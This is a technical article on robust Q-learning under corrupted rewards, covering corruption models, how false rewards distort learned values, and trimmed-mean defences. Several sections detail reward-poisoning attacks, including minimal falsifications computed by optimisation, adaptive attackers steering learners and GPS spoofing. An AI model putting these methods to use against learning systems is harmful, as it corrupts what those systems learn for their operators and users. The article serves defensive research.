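# Robust Q-learning under corrupted rewards

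## Q-learning and the ways its rewards can be falsified

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. The program tries an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its estimate of the action's long-term value. Christopher Watkins introduced the method in his 1989 doctoral thesis. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the right values if the program keeps trying every action in every state. Royal Holloway, University of London, lists this as the first rigorous proof of convergence.

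That proof assumes the rewards are genuine. If a sensor fails or someone tampers with the feedback, the program may learn false values and then act on them. Researchers studying robust Q-learning under corrupted rewards look for variants of the method that still come close to the right values when some of the rewards are false. Much of the theory comes from a series of papers that Sreejeet Maity and Aritra Mitra of North Carolina State University began in 2024.

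### States, actions and long-run value

The standard setting is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and actions. At each step the learner picks an action, receives a reward, and moves to the next state. The reward and next state may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the learner must find the best one without knowing the average rewards or the transition probabilities in advance.

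The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so a reward three steps away is multiplied by γ³. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

The optimal Q-function, Q*, gives each state-action pair the expected discounted sum of rewards for taking that action in that state and acting optimally from then on. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, A and B. It receives a reward of 1 for staying in A, 2 for staying in B, and 0 for crossing to the other room, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

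| Room and action | Reward now | Q* |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 1 | 17.2 |
| A, cross | 0 | 18 |
| B, stay | 2 | 20 |
| B, cross | 0 | 16.2 |

Staying in B forever is worth 2 × 10 = 20. Crossing from A gives no immediate reward but puts the robot in B one step later, so it is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Staying in A for one step before crossing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. So crossing is better in A, even though staying gives a larger immediate reward. Once the table is correct, the best policy is to take the action with the largest entry in each state.

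Q* has a second description, and the proofs about Q-learning rest on it. The Bellman operator, written T, takes any table Q and produces a new one:

(TQ)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

Here R(s,a) is the mean reward of action a in state s, s′ is the random next state, and E denotes the average over next states. Q* is the only table that the operator leaves unchanged. The operator is also a contraction, meaning that if the largest gap between corresponding entries of two tables is d, applying the operator to both reduces it to at most γd. Repeated application therefore makes any starting table converge to Q*. In the two-room example, the largest error in a table of zeros is 20. One application reduces it to 18, a second to 16.2, and the 51st brings it below 0.1.

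The same property limits the error that wrong rewards can cause. If someone changes each mean reward by at most b, the fixed point moves by some distance D. Applying the operator once adds at most b of new error and shrinks the old error to at most γD, so D ≤ b + γD, which gives D ≤ b/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the mean rewards can shift the long-run values by as much as 1.

### Where the reward enters the update

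A learner that knows neither R nor the transition probabilities cannot apply the Bellman operator. Q-learning replaces the averages with a single observation. After taking action a in state s, seeing reward r and arriving in s′, the learner changes one entry of its table:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α) · Q(s,a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one observation moves the entry. The observed reward enters the update only as the r in the square brackets, at full weight and without any check, so an error of δ in the reward shifts the updated entry by αδ.

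Suppose the same robot has a perfect table and a step size of 0.1. It stays in B and should receive a reward of 2, which would leave the entry for staying at 20, but it receives a faulty reading of −100. The bracket becomes −100 + 0.9 × 20 = −82, and the entry falls to 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 82 = 9.8. Crossing out of B, at 16.2, now looks like the better action. The error also spreads to entries whose own rewards are correct. When the robot next crosses from A to B, the update uses 16.2 instead of 20 as the value of being in B, and the entry for crossing from A drops from 18 to about 17.66.

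Later accurate rewards would correct for a single false one. But Maity and Mitra (2024) proved in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* that repeated false rewards can push the learned values arbitrarily far from Q*, even when they make up only a small share of all rewards.

Watkins and Dayan's 1992 theorem assumes that the step sizes sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, and that every state-action pair is tried infinitely often. Whoever runs the learner controls these two conditions. The theorem also assumes that rewards are bounded and that their mean depends only on the state and the action. An adversary who can send a reward of any size, chosen using the full history so far, violates both of these assumptions.

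### Which pairs the learner gets to see

The effect of one false reward depends on how many accurate rewards the learner has for the same state-action pair, which depends on how it collects data.

Under synchronous sampling, the learner observes a reward and a next state for every state-action pair at every step. This requires a generative model, which is a simulator that can start from any state. The assumption is strong, but it makes the mathematics much easier because the learner has exactly t samples for each pair after t steps.

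In asynchronous sampling, each step yields data only on the state-action pair the learner visits, which is closer to what a robot or a recommendation system experiences. A behaviour policy μ chooses the actions. It can differ from the policy the learner ends up recommending, but it must give every action some chance in every state. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, add the usual requirement that the resulting chain of states be irreducible and aperiodic, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other and its visits do not follow a fixed cycle. The two rooms meet this requirement because the learner can cross between them, and it can also stay in a room, which prevents its visits from strictly alternating.

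Under these conditions, each pair accounts for a stable long-run share of the learner's steps. The smallest of these shares is the minimum visitation probability, λmin. Suppose the robot's behaviour policy crosses from A half of the time and from B one time in ten. The robot is in A for a sixth of its steps and in B for five sixths. Staying in B accounts for 75 per cent of steps and each of the other three pairs for one twelfth, so λmin is about 0.083. In 1,200 steps the robot collects about 900 rewards for staying in B and 100 for each of the other pairs, whereas a synchronous learner would collect 1,200 for every pair. With n pairs, λmin cannot exceed 1/n, so it is tiny in a problem with thousands of states.

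Successive states along a single path are also correlated. Many proofs first assume that each step's state is drawn independently from its long-run distribution, then handle the correlated case, called Markovian sampling.

### What an adversary may change

Any learner can be misled if nothing is assumed about how its rewards are corrupted. This is a "no free lunch" theorem by Everitt and colleagues, cited in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020). Each defence therefore starts from a corruption model, which specifies what the adversary can and cannot do. The "adversary" represents the worst case, whether the cause is broken equipment or people with bad intentions.

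Under **Huber contamination**, named after the statistician Peter Huber, the learner sees the true reward with probability 1−ε at each step, and a value chosen by an adversary with probability ε. The adversary can choose a value of any size and base it on the whole history, but cannot influence which rewards are replaced. Examples include a recommendation system in which fake users supply a small share of the clicks, or a vehicle whose sensor occasionally returns nonsense. The number of false rewards varies randomly. With ε at 0.01, a thousand rewards contain ten false ones on average, but may contain five or fifteen.

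Sensing errors and logging failures can corrupt the reading of the next state as well as the reward. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, Maity and Mitra (2026) model both readings as randomly corrupted, each with its own probability of a false value. The two corruptions may be correlated, so the model allows for a single fault that corrupts both readings.

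In several of these papers, the uncorrupted rewards may also be heavy-tailed, with finite variance but occasional very large values. For example, if a shop uses purchase amounts as rewards, most will be small, but an occasional order will be enormous. A defence that discards all large rewards would discard those real orders too and underestimate the average.

**Strong contamination** lets the adversary choose which rewards to falsify. In Maity and Mitra's 2024 version, for synchronous sampling, the adversary knows the decision process and sees everything the learner observes. In any round it attacks, it can rewrite the rewards of all state-action pairs. For every t, it can attack at most a share ε of the first t rounds. With ε = 0.01, it can first attack at round 100 and can attack again by round 200. Like an intruder who reads the logs and waits for a good moment, it can also delay its attacks,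 and after 10,000 rounds without one it can falsify the next 101 in a row.

Maity and Mitra describe this model as more powerful than Huber's, and it clearly is in one respect, since the adversary can choose which rewards to falsify. But the running budget protects the start of learning. Huber's model falsifies rewards at random, so with the same ε, even the first reward is false one time in a hundred.

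An adversary's freedom to choose which rewards to falsify would be much more dangerous under asynchronous sampling. In the example above, the robot crosses out of B on only one step in twelve. An adversary free to pick any 10 per cent of all rewards could therefore falsify practically every reward for that pair, and no averaging method could recover the truth from what remained. Huber's coin excludes this because its odds are the same for every pair, so roughly a share ε of each pair's rewards is false. The asynchronous results of 2026 assume that this coin decides which rewards are corrupted.

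When **changes are limited in size**, the adversary may alter every reward, but each by no more than a fixed amount Δ. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, place an attacker between the environment and the learner who changes the reward r to r + δ, with |δ| ≤ Δ, before the update. The attacker can see the Q-table throughout training. An adaptive attack uses that knowledge, while a non-adaptive one depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They have in mind systems that derive rewards from user feedback such as clicks, viewing time or the mood of a reply. For example, a user who answers a chatbot's friendly greeting with anger gives it a false negative reward. As a real case, they cite Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release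 in 2016.

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, distinguish four levels of attacker knowledge, from an omniscient attacker, who knows the transition probabilities and the true cost of every state-action pair, to a blind one, who has no information. In their example, a drone earns its reward by approaching a destination, with distance measured by GPS, so someone who spoofs the GPS signal can falsify the reward without touching the drone. Huang and Zhu concentrate on "stealthy" attacks, in which the same pair always yields the same false value. Such attacks are hard to detect because the false values are consistent. Methods that look for outliers cannot detect them either, since the attacked pair has no true rewards for comparison.

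**Random relabelling** is noise with fixed error probabilities. Rewards come from a finite list of values, and a table called the confusion matrix gives the probability that each true value is recorded as each other value. With two values, two error rates are enough. Suppose a sensor records whether a parcel was delivered (1) or dropped (0), but records one delivery in five as a drop and one drop in ten as a delivery. An action that always succeeds then earns 0.8 on average, and one that always fails earns 0.1. Wang and colleagues mention sensors affected by temperature and lighting, and human instructors who give very different feedback on the same behaviour. Errors can be far more common in this model than in the others because the defence relies on their regularity. The model also covers continuous rewards if the designer divides their range into intervals.

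**Wholly false learners** appear when several learners pool their results. In federated Q-learning, each learner, or agent, explores its own copy of the same environment and sends summaries to a central server, but keeps its raw rewards private. The honest agents' rewards are clean, and the corruption is in the messages the other agents send. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) lets a share ε of the agents, always less than half, send anything. These agents know the algorithm and everyone's data, and they may collude. In a fleet of twenty warehouse robots with ε at 0.1, two robots could be broken or hijacked. That paper assumes synchronous sampling. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) keeps the same kind of adversary but lets each agent follow its own behaviour policy, so λmin becomes the smallest share of visits across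 all agents and state-action pairs. Honest agents may then send quite different estimates because they have seen different amounts of data, which makes false estimates harder to detect.

### The other "robust Q-learning"

The name "robust Q-learning" more often refers to a different problem, in which the rewards are accurate but the transition probabilities are uncertain. A learner may train in a simulator and then have to act in a world that behaves a little differently. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, assume that the true probabilities may mix the simulator's with a share ρ of any others, and they learn the value of each action in the worst such world. Their update replaces the value of the observed next state with a weighted average of that value (weight 1−ρ) and the value of the worst state (weight ρ). In the two-room example with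 ρ at 0.1, the value of staying in B drops from 20 to 18.2, because the learner allows for a one-in-ten chance of landing in the poorer room. The mixture has the same form as Huber's, but it describes the world in which the learner will act rather than corruption in the training data. The observed reward (a cost, in Wang and Zou's notation) still enters the update at full weight, so a false reading of −100 changes the table exactly as much as it does in ordinary Q-learning.

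## What false rewards do to ordinary Q-learning

Under Huber contamination, where each reward is false with probability ε, ordinary Q-learning can still converge as it does on clean data, but to the values of a different problem.

### Convergence to the wrong table

Q-learning in effect averages the rewards it observes. If a pair's true mean reward is R and the adversary's false values for that pair average F, the observed rewards have the mean

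R̃ = (1−ε) · R + ε · F

Maity and Mitra proved in 2024 that synchronous Q-learning with the usual step sizes then converges with probability 1 to the fixed point of a perturbed Bellman operator, which is the ordinary operator with R̃ in place of R. A learner that receives these rewards is running Q-learning in a decision process that differs from the real one only in its rewards, so the classical convergence theorem applies. They assume that the adversary draws the false values for each state-action pair from a fixed distribution. If the adversary keeps changing that distribution, the table may never converge.

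Suppose that in the two-room example, with γ = 0.9, one in a hundred observed rewards for staying in B is −100 and every other reward is accurate. The mean observed reward for staying in B is then 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.98, slightly less than the reward of 1 for staying in A.

| Room and action | Q* | Value learned |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 17.2 | 10 |
| A, cross | 18 | 8.82 |
| B, stay | 20 | 9.8 |
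| B, cross | 16.2 | 9 |

A robot that starts in A now stays there and collects 10 in the long run instead of 18, even though none of the rewards in room A were corrupted. More data does not help, because false readings keep arriving at the same rate as accurate ones, and a longer run only brings the table closer to the wrong numbers.

### An error with no upper limit

Maity and Mitra constructed a five-state example to show how large the error can get. The learner starts in state 1 and chooses between actions L and R, with rewards d and −d. Either action may take it to a state with a reward of 1 per step (state 2 or 3), where it remains with probability p at each step. Otherwise it ends up in state 4 or 5, which it can never leave and where every reward is 0. The two sides mirror each other, so the expected discounted reward after the first step is β = pγ/(1−γp) for both actions. This gives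 Q*(1,L) = d + β and Q*(1,R) = −d + β, so L is the better action.

The adversary falsifies rewards only in state 1. With probability ε, the learner sees −C for action L and +C for action R, where

C = ((2−ε)d + κ) / ε

and κ is any positive number the adversary likes. Take d = 1, ε = 0.01 and κ = 1. Then C is 2.99/0.01 = 299. The mean observed reward for L is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 299 = −2, and for R it is +2. Both entries are wrong by 3, and R now appears better than L by 4, when in truth it is worse by 2. The best action has flipped, even though 99 per cent of the rewards are accurate.

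In general the error is 2d + κ, and κ can be arbitrarily large. False rewards of size 100,199 give κ = 1,000 and an error of 1,002. Making corruption rarer does not limit the error either, because the shift in the mean is ε times the distance between the false reward and the true one, and the adversary chooses that distance. If only one reward in a million is false, a false value of 2,999,999 still produces the original error of 3.

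The example is mild in that the learner never returns to state 1, so the error in that state's mean reward enters the table only once. A robot that stays in B collects the faulty reward repeatedly, so a shift of 1.02 in the mean reward became an error of 10.2 in the table.

### When each change has a size limit

If the false values are limited in size, so that they shift the mean rewards by at most b, the contraction argument from the introduction keeps the error in the learned table to at most b/(1−γ). Huang and Zhu proved this bound in 2019 for Q-learning with consistently falsified costs. In *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they named it the "No Butterfly Effect" theorem because a small falsification cannot cause a large change in the values. The error of 10.2 in the two-room example equals this bound.

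The same bound covers Huber contamination if the false rewards are bounded. If each lies within M of the true mean, then b is at most εM, and the error is at most εM/(1−γ). A defence that limits how far any single reward can move an estimate could therefore reduce the error a great deal, even without identifying which rewards are false.

An adversary who varies the corruption over time can prevent the Q-table from settling, leaving no fixed point to compare with Q*. Zhang and colleagues showed that the error is still bounded. If the adversary changes each reward by at most Δ, in any pattern and even while watching the Q-table, then with probability 1 every entry eventually stays within Δ/(1−γ) of Q*. The bound is tight, because adding Δ to every reward raises every entry by exactly Δ/(1−γ).

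But adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the ranking of the actions. To change what the learner does, the adversary must close the gap between the best action and a rival. In the worst case, the best action's Q-value falls by b/(1−γ) and the rival's rises by the same amount, so the best action stays ranked first if the gap exceeds 2b/(1−γ).

In the two-room example, the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best is 0.8, in room A, where crossing is worth 18 and staying is worth 17.2. Shifts in mean reward smaller than 0.04 cannot change the best policy. When ε is 0.01, false readings within 4 of the true mean therefore leave the best policy unchanged.

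The guarantee is conservative. An adversary who makes the same changes every time would need to raise the reward for staying in A by 0.4 and lower the rewards for crossing from A and staying in B by 0.4 each to make both actions in A worth 14. Any larger shift of this kind makes staying better.

Zhang and colleagues also found a level of Δ above which an attack always succeeds. The attacker first chooses a false Q-table that raises the target action's entry by Δ/(1+γ) and lowers the competing actions' entries by the same amount, then uses the Bellman equation to compute the rewards that would produce it. No reward has to change by more than Δ, and the target action ends up with the highest Q-value if Δ exceeds (1+γ)/2 times its original shortfall from the best action. For staying in A, this threshold is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

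Such an attack can be slow because it must wait for the learner's random exploration to cover the whole problem, which can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states. An adaptive attacker who watches the Q-table can steer the learner to the target states one after another. Zhang and colleagues proved that this takes only polynomially many steps if the target states are few and the attacker may make larger changes. They advise designers to choose rewards that make the best actions much more valuable than the others. This helps only if the attacker's limit does not grow with the rewards.

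### The robust region

Suppose an attacker wants Q-learning to learn a particular target policy. Huang and Zhu measure the distance D from Q* to the nearest Q-table in which that policy is best. By the bound above, the attacker has to change the costs by at least (1−γ)D to succeed. The attack therefore fails if the falsified costs stay inside a ball of that radius around the true costs, which Huang and Zhu call the robust region.

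The region depends on the target. To make staying in A look best, the attacker has to raise one entry by 0.4 and lower another by 0.4, so D is 0.4 and the radius is 0.04. To make crossing out of B look best, the attacker has to close a gap of 3.8, so D is 1.9 and the radius is 0.19. No minimum radius holds for all problems, since two tables can be almost identical and still recommend different actions.

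Leaving the ball is necessary for the attacker but not sufficient, so Huang and Zhu also give an exact condition. The attack succeeds exactly when, under the falsified costs, deviating from the target policy for a single step always has a higher long-run cost than following it. This condition is a set of linear inequalities, so an attacker who knows the decision process can find the smallest successful falsification with standard optimisation software.

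Some attackers can falsify costs only in certain states. They can still impose the target policy, whatever the true costs are, if a condition that depends only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor holds.

To calculate its own robust region, the learner would need to know the attacker's target and the true Q*, which it is still trying to learn.

### Problems that resist cheap attacks

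An attacker may care less about the size of each change than about the total over all of training. Suppose the attacker wants the two-room robot to stay in A, and reports a reward of −10 instead of 0 whenever it crosses to B. Crossing is then worth −10 + 18 = 8, compared with 10 for staying. Once the robot has learned this, it rarely crosses, so the attacker rarely needs to falsify a reward.

In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked out when attacks with such little corruption are possible. They study linear Markov decision processes, in which a list of d numbers, called features, describes each state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of the features. A finite table is the special case in which every pair has its own feature. Training lasts T episodes of fixed length. The learner is "no-regret", meaning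 that its average shortfall per episode against the best policy shrinks to zero. They call a problem attackable if the attacker can make any such learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, using total corruption that grows more slowly than T.

Their test is an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for false reward parameters that give the target action the largest possible margin over every other action, in every state that the target policy visits. The attacker can't change the rewards for the target actions, and the parameters must stay within a fixed size limit. The learning problem is attackable if and only if the largest achievable margin is positive.

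If the margin is positive, the attacker can proceed as in the two-room example and alter rewards only when the learner deviates, which a no-regret learner does less and less often. If the margin is not positive, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the problem intrinsically robust, and a successful attack needs a budget that grows in proportion to T. They prove this using LSVI-UCB, a standard learning algorithm with no special defences. A successful attack on it with a slower-growing budget would yield false parameters with a positive margin, which the test has already ruled out.

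A one-step decision shows where the resistance comes from. Suppose the target action's features lie exactly halfway between those of two other actions. Under any linear reward function, the target action earns the average of the other two, so it can never beat both. The attacker cannot lower one action's value without changing the values of related actions. When each state-action pair has its own feature, this protection disappears, and only the limit on the size of the false rewards constrains the attacker.

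The experiments used three simulated control tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run, and balancing a pendulum. The attacker wanted the car to climb the opposite hill, the cheetah to run backwards, and the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees. None of these tasks is linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues first trained a neural network to find features that made each one approximately linear. They collected 100 of these approximately linear versions that the test classified as attackable and 100 that it classified as robust, and attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes.

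In every version marked attackable, the attacker's total corruption of the rewards levelled off. The learner adopted the target behaviour in 97 to 100 per cent of these cases, depending on the task. In the versions marked robust, the attack failed in 92 to 95 per cent of cases when judged by total corruption, and in 88 to 93 per cent when judged by the learner's behaviour.

These predictions are good, but they concern the learned features more than the tasks. Feature training is partly random, and the same task was attackable in some runs and robust in others. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that the guarantee may not hold for the original, non-linear task. The theorem also does not directly cover Q-learning with a constant rate of random exploration, which is not a no-regret learner. It never stops trying other actions, so an attacker who falsifies the rewards for those actions has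 to keep doing so.

### Defences that choose a different policy

Some defences work with the false rewards and try to find a policy that will still do reasonably well. They do not change the Q-learning update. They need a complete table of the poisoned rewards and the transition probabilities, neither of which is available to a Q-learner.

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker wants a particular target policy to come out best by a chosen margin, and makes the smallest change to the rewards that achieves this. The change is measured by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The attacker can change as many rewards as necessary, by any amount. Because it makes the smallest change that works, it makes a rival policy look worse only until that policy trails the target by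 exactly the margin. So if a policy differs from the target in one action and trails by exactly that much, it may have trailed by less or even beaten the target under the true rewards.

The learner can use the suspects to work out every possible true reward table that would have led such an attacker to produce the observed table. It then picks the policy whose worst score across these possible tables is highest. The score is the long-run discounted reward multiplied by 1−γ, which puts it on the scale of a single step's reward.

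For Euclidean distance, this reduces to a linear programme, which a computer can solve efficiently. The programme maximises the policy's score under the poisoned rewards, while requiring the policy's visits to overlap at least as much with each suspect's visits as with the target's. Under this constraint, undoing the attack cannot lower the policy's score, so its true score is at least as high as the score the learner can calculate from the poisoned rewards.

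In a four-state example, the best policy has a true score of 0.34. The attacker's target policy looks best under the poisoned rewards, with a score of 0.11, but its true score is −0.42. The defence policy differs from the target in only one state, where it takes the truly better action 94 per cent of the time. This raises the true score to 0.03, which recovers a good part of the loss but is still well below the best policy's score.

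The learner also needs a good estimate of the attacker's margin. If it assumes an upper limit that is too low, it finds no suspects and adopts the attacker's policy unchanged. If nobody has attacked and the limit is too high, it may abandon the best policy. Noise also hides which policies trail by exactly the margin. In simulations with 9 and 18 states, Banihashem and colleagues found that random noise added after the attack reduced the defence's score more than noise added before it. A looser criterion for suspects helped with noisy rewards but could lower the score when there was no noise.

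In the version published in 2023, Banihashem and colleagues also considered attackers that measure the size of their changes to the rewards differently. If the attacker minimises the sum of the absolute changes, an efficient defence still exists. If it minimises the largest single change, no guarantee is possible for some poisoned rewards, and finding the best defence is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. If the learner has no information about how the attacker measures its changes, it may have no guarantee.

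A clever attacker would also adjust the margin after seeing how the defender responds. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) models this as a game over T rounds. In each round, the attacker sees the true rewards and poisons them using one of finitely many settings. The defender sees only the poisoned rewards, picks one of its own D settings and computes a policy. The attacker then sees the defender's setting, its policy and its method of choosing settings, and the defender learns its policy's score under the true rewards.

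The defender can choose its settings with Exp3, a standard algorithm for repeated choices that reveal only the chosen option's payoff. Over T rounds with D possible settings, its total shortfall against the best single setting in hindsight is at most of order √(T·D·ln D), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. When an adversary also picks the true rewards, no defender can beat √T growth, even if it sees those rewards after each round. If the true rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a second algorithm does better, and the shortfall can grow as slowly as log T when the attacker's strategy changes smoothly. Defences that ignore the poisoned rewards and the structure of the attack can fall behind by a constant amount per round.

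The comparison is with the defender's own best setting, which may still be far from the best policy. Nika and colleagues also give the defender its true score after every round. A Q-learner that sees only the corrupted reward has no such score to check itself against.

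## Replacing each reward with a trimmed mean

A Q-learner can, however, check a new reward against the earlier rewards for the same state-action pair. Maity and Mitra built their 2024 algorithm on this idea. At every step, the learner estimates each pair's mean reward from the pair's whole history, using a method from robust statistics that tolerates false values. It then updates the Q-table with this estimate instead of the newest reward. Maity and Mitra proved that under strong contamination the error stays limited, however large the false rewards are. Their proof assumes synchronous sampling, and they needed further work to extend it to a single stream of experience.

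### The trimmed mean

The estimator comes from Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*. It takes M values, of which an adversary may have replaced a share ε, and works in three steps:

1. Split the values into two halves.
2. Sort the first half and find two cut-offs, so that a share ζ of that half lies below the lower one and a share ζ above the upper one.
3. In the second half, raise every value below the lower cut-off to that cut-off, lower every value above the upper one in the same way, and take the average.

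Statisticians traditionally call an average of this kind a Winsorized mean and reserve "trimmed mean" for one that discards the extreme values. Lugosi and Mendelson call their variant a trimmed mean, and so do Maity and Mitra.

Suppose the rewards for staying in room B now vary around their mean of 2, and the robot has 20 readings, one of them false. The cut-offs here are the second-smallest and second-largest values in the first half of the readings, chosen by hand because Lugosi and Mendelson's formula needs hundreds of readings.

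| Half | Readings in order of size |
|---|---|
| First | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Second | −100, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 6 |

The cut-offs are 1 and 4. In the second half, −100 and 0 become 1, and 6 becomes 4, which gives an average of 1.9. The next table compares this average with the mean and median of all 20 readings and shows what happens if the false reading is much larger.

| Estimate | False reading of −100 | False reading of −1,000,000 |
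|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.05 | −49,998.05 |
| Median | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The median resists the false reading just as well, but it estimates the wrong quantity. These rewards are skewed, with many small values and a few large ones, so their median lies below their mean, and more data would not remove the difference. The median is better only in special cases. For example, if a pair's uncorrupted rewards are always identical, the median recovers them exactly once uncorrupted readings are in the majority. Maity and Mitra point out in their 2026 paper on asynchronous learning that the corruption then leaves no lasting error.

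The trimmed mean also distorts skewed data a little, as when it lowered an uncorrupted 6 to 4. But it changes only the values in the tails, so the distortion stays small if the trimmed share is small.

That share can't be too small, though. If two of the ten readings in the first half had been −100, the lower cut-off would itself have been −100, and any false reading of −100 in the second half would have passed unchanged. Lugosi and Mendelson therefore trim a good deal more than the share of false values. In Maity and Mitra's notation, their formula is

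ζ = 8ε + 24 · log(4/δ) / M

where δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts and log is the natural logarithm. The lower cut-off lies below the upper one only if ζ is less than one half. With ε and δ both at 0.01, this takes at least 343 readings. If ε is 1/16 or more, no amount of data is enough.

Splitting the data makes the cut-offs independent of the values the learner averages, which simplifies the proof. *Improved subsample-and-aggregate via the private modified winsorized mean* (2025), which develops a related estimator for private data analysis, describes the split as an arbitrary choice and drops it in the practical version. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) proves that the classical trimmed mean, which discards extremes without splitting the data, has an error of the same order.

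The classical version also trims much less. With 1,000 readings and the same ε and δ, it discards 16 at each end, or 1.6 per cent, while Lugosi and Mendelson's formula sets the cut-offs about 22 per cent from each end. Maity and Mitra's proof uses only the estimator's error bound, so a learner could switch to the classical version and keep a guarantee of the same form.

### Where the square root of ε comes from

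Lugosi and Mendelson proved that, with probability at least 1−δ, the trimmed mean satisfies

|estimate − true mean| ≤ Cσ · ( √ε + √( log(4/δ) / M ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the honest values and C is a constant that does not depend on the data. The formula does not include the size of the false values.

The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulates. Even without an adversary, the plain mean has a much weaker guarantee for heavy-tailed data. If the honest values are known only to have finite variance, its best error bound is of order σ/√(δM). For a failure probability of δ = 1/10,000, that is 100σ/√M, compared with about 3.3σ/√M for the trimmed mean, ignoring constants.

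The first term is the error due to corruption. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share p of the uncorrupted values can lie further than σ/√p from their mean. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the cut-offs sit near the most extreme 1 per cent of uncorrupted values on each side. The cut-offs are then at most about 10σ from the mean, and after clipping, no corrupted value can be further away than that. If 1 per cent of the values are each off by 10σ, they shift the average by 0.1σ, which is σ√ε. Clipping the uncorrupted values in the tails shifts the average by at most a similar amount.

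Lugosi and Mendelson also showed that no estimator can achieve a corruption error of smaller order than √ε for every distribution with finite variance. If the tails fall off at least as fast as a normal distribution's, the cut-offs lie closer to the mean, and the trimmed mean's corruption error drops to order ε√log(1/ε).

### The algorithm, line by line

Before training, the user sets the number of steps T, the step size α, the corruption fraction ε and an acceptable failure probability δ. Let n be the number of state-action pairs. At step t, the learner does the following for every pair:

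1. It draws a next state s′, observes a reward that may be false, and adds the reward to the pair's history.
2. It computes the trimmed mean of the whole history, with the failure probability set to δ₁ = δ/(2nT).
3. If the estimate is larger in size than a threshold Gₜ, it replaces the estimate with Gₜ or −Gₜ, keeping the sign. The result is r̃.
4. It updates the table: Q(s,a) ← (1−α) · Q(s,a) + α · [ r̃ + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

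The last line is the usual Q-learning update with r̃ in place of r. The next state is still a single fresh observation, because the adversary in this model can falsify only rewards.

In the introduction's example, a false reading of −100 cut the robot's entry for staying in B from 20 to 9.8. If the update instead uses the estimate of 1.9 from the 20 readings above, with the same step size of 0.1, the bracket is 1.9 + 18 = 19.9 and the entry falls only to 19.99.

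The trimmed mean requires that at most a fraction ε of its inputs be corrupted. Under synchronous sampling, every state-action pair receives one reward per round, so the adversary's running budget keeps each pair's history within this limit at every step.

The failure probability δ₁ has to be tiny because the learner computes nT estimates and all of them should be accurate. For the two-room robot, with four pairs, 10,000 steps and δ at 0.01, there are 40,000 estimates, and δ₁ is about one in eight million. The trimmed mean still works well with such a small δ₁ because its factor, √log(4/δ₁), is only about 4.2, while the corresponding factor for the plain mean, 1/√δ₁, is about 2,800.

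The threshold depends on r̄, a known limit on the size of honest rewards:

- for t up to 2·log(4/δ₁), rounded up: Gₜ = 2r̄
- after that: Gₜ = r̄ + C·r̄ · ( √( log(4/δ₁) / t ) + √ε )

In the robot's case, the first phase lasts 35 steps, which is too short. With ε at 0.01 and such a small δ₁, the lower cut-off falls below the upper one only after 988 steps. Maity and Mitra acknowledge in their 2026 paper on batching that both they and Lugosi and Mendelson implicitly assume a trimmed share small enough for the cut-offs to exist. To fix this, the learner can extend the first phase until the cut-offs exist, using any estimate between −2r̄ and 2r̄ in the meantime. This changes only the constants in the final error bound.

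### Why the estimate needs a threshold

An estimate may fail with probability δ₁, and the trimmed mean's guarantee doesn't bound the error when it does. Under Huber contamination, for example, the number of false rewards is random, so a history may contain more of them than the trimming allows for. A false reward of 10³⁰ could then enter the average. These failures are so rare that they would hardly matter if the error were bounded, but the adversary can make it arbitrarily large.

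One bad estimate would also invalidate the analysis of later updates. When the learner updates a state-action pair, it uses the value of one random next state instead of the average over all possible next states. The resulting noise is as large as the differences between entries in the Q-table, and those entries depend on every earlier reward estimate. The standard inequality for adding up this noise requires a limit on each term that holds with certainty. The threshold provides that limit.

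A threshold that is too low would clip accurate estimates and add a lasting error. Maity and Mitra's formula avoids this. A pair's true mean reward is at most r̄ in size, and an accurate estimate differs from it by at most the rest of Gₜ, so an accurate estimate never exceeds the threshold. Therefore, with probability at least 1−δ/2, the learner never clips an estimate after the first phase.

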